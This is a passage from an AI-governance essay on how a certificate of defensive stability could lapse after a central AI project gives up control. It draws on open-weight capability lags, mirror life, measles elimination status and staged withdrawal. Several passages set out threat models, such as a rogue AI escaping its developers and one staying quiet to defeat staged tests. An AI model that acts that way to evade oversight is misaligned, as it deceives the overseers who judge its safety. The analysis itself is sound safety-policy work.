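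Someone who fears concentrated power may not have to accept weak evidence. The table compares handing back control now with keeping it for ten more years, but waiting six months for another independent test would add only about a 0.5% chance of a permanent regime, assuming a 1% yearly risk. Frequent tests with firm dates would reduce the danger from the project without weakening the evidence as much as a much lower threshold would, as long as the project's leaders could not keep ordering one more test.

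## How the balance can change after certification

Even a correct verdict describes the world only at the time of the tests. The example certificate is for a risk below 0.1% a year for ten years, which is a long time in AI. At the end of 2016, nobody had trained a GPT model. In ten years, dangerous capabilities can spread to more people, someone can invent a new kind of attack, defenses can wear out, and attackers can learn to get around those that still work.

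### Capabilities that spread

Training the best model gets more expensive every year, but matching last year's best model gets cheaper, partly because algorithms become more efficient. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, concludes that governments can't keep a fixed capability, such as helping a beginner attack a power grid, in a few hands for long. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium, until the traces in ordinary soil were enough and inspectors had to watch everyone who owned land.

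Toner, a former OpenAI board member, calls the time between a capability's first appearance in a leading model and its wide availability an *adaptation buffer*. During this time, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) also recommends preparation, because controlling who has a capability gets harder as the number of developers grows.

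One way to estimate the buffer is to measure how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its general capabilities index, compared with three months in an earlier estimate. For cyberattacks, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, did about as well on short tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. In a simulated company network, it got as far as a closed model almost seven months older.

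These figures may be too low. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones, which developers can't train for, and suggests that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. AISI also warns that its result doesn't predict how soon open models will match the large jump in cyber skills that two closed models made in April 2026. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, in a later test even the best open-weight model was far behind the leading American models at turning software flaws into working attacks.

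Most defenses take longer to install than four to seven months. If an enterprise needs five months to halve its known weaknesses, it still has 57% of them after four months and 38% after seven. Defenders can make up the difference only if they start before the first dangerous model exists:

warning needed = time to install the defense − lag

| Defense | Time to install | Warning needed with a 4-month lag | Warning needed with a 7-month lag |
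|---|---|---|---|
| A typical enterprise fixes three-quarters of its known weaknesses | 10 months | 6 months | 3 months |
| The new American rules on DNA suppliers take full effect | 11 months | 7 months | 4 months |
| Most schools and hospitals get clean air (assumed time) | 5 years | 4 years 8 months | 4 years 5 months |

Toner proposes to lengthen the buffer by delaying the release of open versions and forecasting dangerous capabilities earlier. She doubts this would be enough if AI advanced so fast that several new threats arrived within a few years. A new technique could also eliminate the buffer by making already downloaded models much more dangerous. As AISI points out, nobody can recall an open-weight model or restore safeguards that a user has removed.

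Handing back control would probably shorten the lead that the best models have over those the public can download. A central project with a monopoly might keep that lead at two years. If competing firms then reduced it to four months, defenses planned around two years' notice would arrive too late. A certificate should therefore state the lead it assumes.

The buffer offers little protection against rogue AI, because a leading model that escapes its developers could be dangerous on the day it first appears. Toner limits her argument to misuse for a different reason. Societies have often adapted to malicious people using new tools, but they have no experience with machines smarter and more capable than people, so she is much less hopeful that they could adapt to such machines.

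### Attacks that no indicator covered

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* about *mirror life*, organisms built from mirror images of the molecules that all known life uses. Nobody has made such an organism, and the scientists thought making one would take at least another decade. But they feared that immune systems would largely fail to recognize a mirror bacterium, which could then infect people, animals and plants. They recommended that nobody try to create one.

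A project that certified the world's biological defenses in 2023 would probably have left out mirror life. Its indicators would have covered pathogens built like known ones. The verdict might still have been true for the next ten years, since the technology to create mirror life didn't exist, but after December 2024 nobody could have relied on the original list of threats.

Some defenses would help against many unforeseen attacks. A filter removes particles from the air whether or not anyone has identified them, while a vaccine works only against particular diseases. A certificate based on filters and masks should therefore stay valid longer than one based on lists of known pathogens. But masks would not protect crops or forests from a mirror bacterium.

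Mirror life is also an encouraging example, because researchers noticed the danger early and published a warning. Defenders would get no warning if a rogue AI discovered a new kind of attack and kept it secret. One could estimate from past discoveries how often new kinds of attack appear. If experts had added two serious ones to their lists in twenty years, the chance of another would be about 10% a year, but AI that speeds up research could make it much higher.

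### Neglect and adaptation

Defenses also need money after people have stopped worrying. In 2006 California began building a pandemic reserve that included mobile hospitals, about 50 million N95 masks and 2,400 portable ventilators. In 2011, during a budget crisis, the state stopped paying to maintain the reserve, which saved less than $6 million a year. By March 2020 it was handing out expired masks. An inspection report that was accurate in 2010 could have been badly wrong ten years later.

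For any defense with high coverage, a similar decline can look small in the statistics, but the uncovered share shows it more clearly. The Rio Times' *US and Mexico Lose Measles-Free Status* (2026) reports that the share of American kindergarten children vaccinated against measles fell from 95.2% in 2019–2020 to 92.4% in 2025–2026. That is a drop of less than three percentage points, but the unvaccinated share rose by more than half, from 4.8% to 7.6%.

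A handover would make neglect of the defenses more likely. If the world has been certified safe, a finance minister has a good excuse to cut the budget for wastewater sequencing, and each year without an incident makes the next cut easier to defend.

Attackers can respond to what the defenders measured by switching to other routes. When British banks introduced cards with chips and PINs in the 2000s, fraud in shops fell, but fraud by telephone and internet, where the chip was no help, increased. Suppose that 100 attackers make one attempt each. Ninety use a route on which one attempt in 10,000 succeeds, and the other 10 use an untested route on which one in 100 succeeds. On average, about 0.11 of the 100 attempts succeed. If all the attackers switch to the untested route because of a published certificate, the average rises to 1, although no defense has become weaker.

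### The argument that the balance rarely changes

All this may overstate how easily technology upsets the balance between attack and defense. Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, notes that the cost of computing has fallen about ten-million-fold since the 1970s, but hackers have neither taken over the world nor disappeared. The cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen about a million-fold without a noticeable change in biological attacks. The share of the world's population that dies in war each year has varied a lot since 1400 but shows almost no long-run trend, despite the change from swords to airstrikes.

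Tabarrok's tentative explanation is that attackers also have to defend themselves. An invader has to hold the land it conquers, and hackers need good security, so a technology that makes attack easier creates problems for everyone. His follow-up, *A Theory of Equilibrium in the Offense-Defense Balance*, adds that defenders spend more when they have more to lose. If $10,000 worth of drones could sink a $10 billion aircraft carrier, a navy would pay for any countermeasure that cost less than the carrier.

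The evidence that the offense-defense balance rarely changes is weaker than it first appears. Cullen (2024), in *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"*, objects that war deaths don't measure the balance, because strong defenses can make wars longer and deadlier, as they did in the First World War. Cybercrime hasn't been entirely stable either. The median loss per incident has risen fifteenfold since 2008.

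The explanation also doesn't fit the attackers who matter most for a certificate. In the discussion of Tabarrok's essay, Wei Dai pointed out that someone who wants to destroy the world with a pathogen has nothing to defend. Another reader, gwern, gave the example of nuclear weapons designed to poison whole continents. These appear feasible, but no government has had a use for them, so they don't show up in the statistics on war deaths.

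Timing is the main problem for a certificate. Cullen argues that an attacker may need only a temporary advantage, and that a return to balance a few decades later does not help a society that has already been destroyed. Navies can respond to drones because they have other ships and time to develop countermeasures. One commenter suggested that a fixed delay in defense might matter little while attacks are slow but become decisive once they are fast. The months a hospital needs to install a patch are one such delay.

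Even taken at face value, six centuries of history would not be enough to show that the risk is within the example certificate's limit. If we count 1400 to 2013 as 613 years without a world-ending shift, the rule for quiet records gives an upper bound of about 0.5% a year, five times that limit. Most of those years also came before anyone had weapons that could have caused such a shift.

Tabarrok's argument is better evidence about attacks on defenders, such as banks, that can take a loss, learn from it and spend more on defense. It gives a project some reason to expect its verdict on ordinary cybercrime to last longer than its verdict on engineered pathogens. But the argument assumes that defenders keep responding, and they may stop if a certificate leads them to believe that the danger is over.

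### Measles as a status that can lapse

Public health officials already certify a form of safety that can be lost. A country has eliminated measles when the virus no longer spreads among its residents, even if travelers still bring in cases. It loses this status if one lineage of the virus circulates without interruption for at least 12 months. To regain it, the country must show the Pan American Health Organization that it has interrupted transmission for at least 12 consecutive months (PAHO, 2025). An independent commission reviews the evidence, so a government can't decide on its own that an outbreak doesn't count.

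Canada had been free of measles since 1998. An outbreak that began in October 2024 caused more than 5,000 confirmed cases, and on November 10, 2025, PAHO announced that Canada had lost its elimination status. Canada declared the outbreak over on October 19, 2026, but as The Rio Times explains, this didn't automatically restore the status.

The United States had held measles elimination status since 2000. PAHO dates its outbreak from January 20, 2025, so it reached the twelve-month limit on January 20, 2026. PAHO's *Measles elimination status in the United States and Mexico* (2026) says the commission first planned to review the American and Mexican cases on April 13. In March the commission moved the reviews to its regular annual meeting in November, a change that PAHO's *Update on the review of measles elimination status* (2026) describes as a way to simplify the process. The United States,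 Mexico and Bolivia all lost their status on November 17, 2026, ten months after the American outbreak had reached the limit. By then the United States had more than 5,400 confirmed cases for the year, the most since 1991.

PAHO considers the Americas free of measles only while every country is. The region has held that status for only about three of the ten years since first earning it in 2016. Xinhua's *U.S., Mexico, Bolivia lose measles elimination status* (2026) reports that the region regained it in 2024, after Venezuela and Brazil had interrupted transmission, and lost it a year later because of Canada. If an attack could start anywhere and spread everywhere, one country's lapse would likewise void a certificate of defensive stability.

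A central project could copy the independent commission and adopt an equally precise rule for losing the status, but the rule would need a different trigger. A country loses its measles status only after a year of continuous infection, and a certificate that lapsed only after a rogue AI had done comparable harm would be useless. It would have to lapse at earlier signs, equivalent to vaccination falling below the 95% that PAHO recommends.

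Measles is also easier to manage than rogue AI. Officials can count cases directly, but nobody can observe defensive stability. The virus doesn't study the vaccine to get around it, and a country that loses control can vaccinate more people and try again. Losing elimination status has little practical effect. Gulf News' *Measles resurgence ends elimination status in the US and Mexico* calls the American loss largely symbolic, and the head of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention responded that vaccination, not the designation, protects Americans. A lapse in certification that returned exceptional powers to a central project would meet far more resistance. If a commission could delay a symbolic decision until November, a commission deciding whether to return those powers might delay for much longer.

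### How long a verdict lasts

If the chance of an overturning change is h each year, and the years are independent, then

chance that the verdict still holds after n years = (1 − h)ⁿ

| Yearly chance of an overturning change | Still holds after 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 98% | 90% | 82% |
| 10% | 90% | 59% | 35% |
| 30% | 70% | 17% | 3% |

Several modest risks can add up to 10% a year. If the yearly chance were 4% for the spread of a dangerous capability, 2% for a new kind of attack, 3% for neglect and 2% for adaptation by attackers, the combined chance would be just under 11%. Nobody has measured these rates, and they would probably rise in years when AI improved quickly.

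The table assumes the verdict was true at the start. In the earlier example, three independent passes raised the probability of stability to 92%, just above the project's 90% threshold. At a 10% yearly chance of change, that probability would fall back to 90% in under three months. Even at 2%, it would take only about 13 months. To rely on its evidence for years, a project would need to exceed its threshold by a wide margin or keep collecting new evidence.

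An expiry date would force people to review the certification, but its effect depends on what happens if they can't agree. If the project's powers return automatically, anyone who wants that outcome only has to block the renewal. If nothing happens, governments can ignore the date. Expiry dates have a poor record of limiting emergency powers. President Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in 1979 under a law that requires yearly renewal, and presidents were still renewing it more than four decades later.

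Repeated testing is more useful, but frequent tests create false alarms. Suppose, as before, that 90% of stable worlds and 30% of unstable ones pass each test, and that the results are independent.

| Schedule | Average time until a test reveals that the world has become unstable | Chance of a false alarm within five years if the world stays stable |
|---|---|---|
| One test a year | 11 months | 41% |
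| One test every three months | 3 months | 88% |
| One test every three months, with a second test after each failure | 5 months | 18% |

(The last row assumes the second test happens immediately.) Yearly tests would be too slow if open-weight models catch up in four to seven months. Quarterly tests would be fast enough, but if a single failure were enough to restore the project's powers, even a stable world would almost certainly lose its freedom within a few years. A first failure should therefore lead to another test and perhaps some temporary precautions.

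### Withdrawing powers in stages

Every test before a handover takes place while the project still protects the world. Only withdrawing the project's powers shows directly how the world manages without them, and the project can do this gradually. It might first raise the limit on unlicensed training runs, then end its trade sanctions, and finally give up its kill switches.

Each stage would have to be long enough for its consequences to appear. If the project allowed outside firms to train more capable models, open versions might follow four to seven months later, and criminals would need more time to learn to use them. Three stages of 18 months would take four and a half years. If the project had a 1% chance each year of turning into a permanent regime, the delay would add a risk of about 4%, or less if each stage weakened the project.

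Suppose that an unstable world has a 50% chance of a serious but survivable incident in each stage, and a stable world has a 5% chance. If the probability of stability is 56% after a single passed test, one stage without an incident would raise it to 71%, and three would raise it to about 90%. These quiet stages are far better evidence than a quiet record under the project's full protection, because an unstable world would now be expected to show some damage.

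A patient rogue AI would have a strong reason to stay quiet until the last stage of withdrawal. If it did, stable and unstable worlds would look the same, and three quiet stages would not change the probability that the world is stable. The powers that remain at each stage could also be the ones preventing a catastrophe, so the final withdrawal would always be untested.

*You Don't Understand the Offense-Defense Balance* makes the more basic objection that engineers usually make a technology safer by releasing early versions and correcting what goes wrong, but they can hardly do that when one mistake could be catastrophic. For the same reason, staged withdrawal suits some powers better than others. A government that raised the limit on training runs could lower it again, though it couldn't recall models that people had released in the meantime. Governments can learn most from stages where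 failures are frequent and small, as in ordinary cybercrime, and least about the risk of a single engineered pandemic.

### Taking powers back

If the defenses fail after the handover, somebody may need emergency powers again. An agreement could specify in advance what would trigger them. For example, the trigger could be an open-weight model passing a test of whether it can help with biological weapons, or defenders missing more than half of the planted rogue agents in two trials in a row. These triggers would take effect sooner than the measles rule and make it harder for a leader to invent an emergency.

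Giving the project a right to return could still undo the handover. To return quickly, the project would have to keep its staff, its registry of chips and its ability to shut down other people's data centers. Firms and governments that knew it could come back might obey it to avoid giving it a reason to do so. Whoever controlled the tests that triggered its return would hold much of the project's former power without having to justify it every day.

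Without such a right, a mistaken verdict could be extremely harmful. Governments would have to negotiate new restrictions during an emergency, when some of them might benefit from delay. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* notes that nuclear nonproliferation took an international agency, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. It was somewhat enforceable because the weapons depend on enriched uranium. Restricting chips could similarly help governments control the training of new models, but not the use of models that people have already copied.

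Whether the right to return is worth keeping depends partly on how confident people are in the verdict. As before, let the harm from a decade of needless delay be 1, from an early handover 9 and from a permanent regime 27. Suppose the right would cut the harm from an early handover from 9 to 3, but there is a 5% chance over the decade that someone would use it to set up a permanent regime. The expected harm from that abuse is 5% of 27, or 1.35.

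| Probability that the world is stable | Expected benefit of the right | Expected cost of abuse |
|---|---|---|
| 56% | 2.6 | 1.35 |
| 90% | 0.6 | 1.35 |

The right does more good than harm only when the evidence is weak. If the chance of abuse were 1%, the expected loss from abuse would be only 0.27, and the right would be worth keeping even with strong evidence. The numbers are invented, but they show why limits on the right matter as much as the evidence for the verdict.

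The agreement could reduce the danger by restoring only the power needed to address the failure. If an open-weight model made pathogens easier to design, governments could require all DNA suppliers to screen their orders without putting anyone back in charge of AI training. Restored powers could end after 90 days unless a body outside the project voted to extend them. Another limited power would be the emergency brake that Buterin would accept. Nobody could use it to favor one country, but it would also stop the AI systems that defenders were using.
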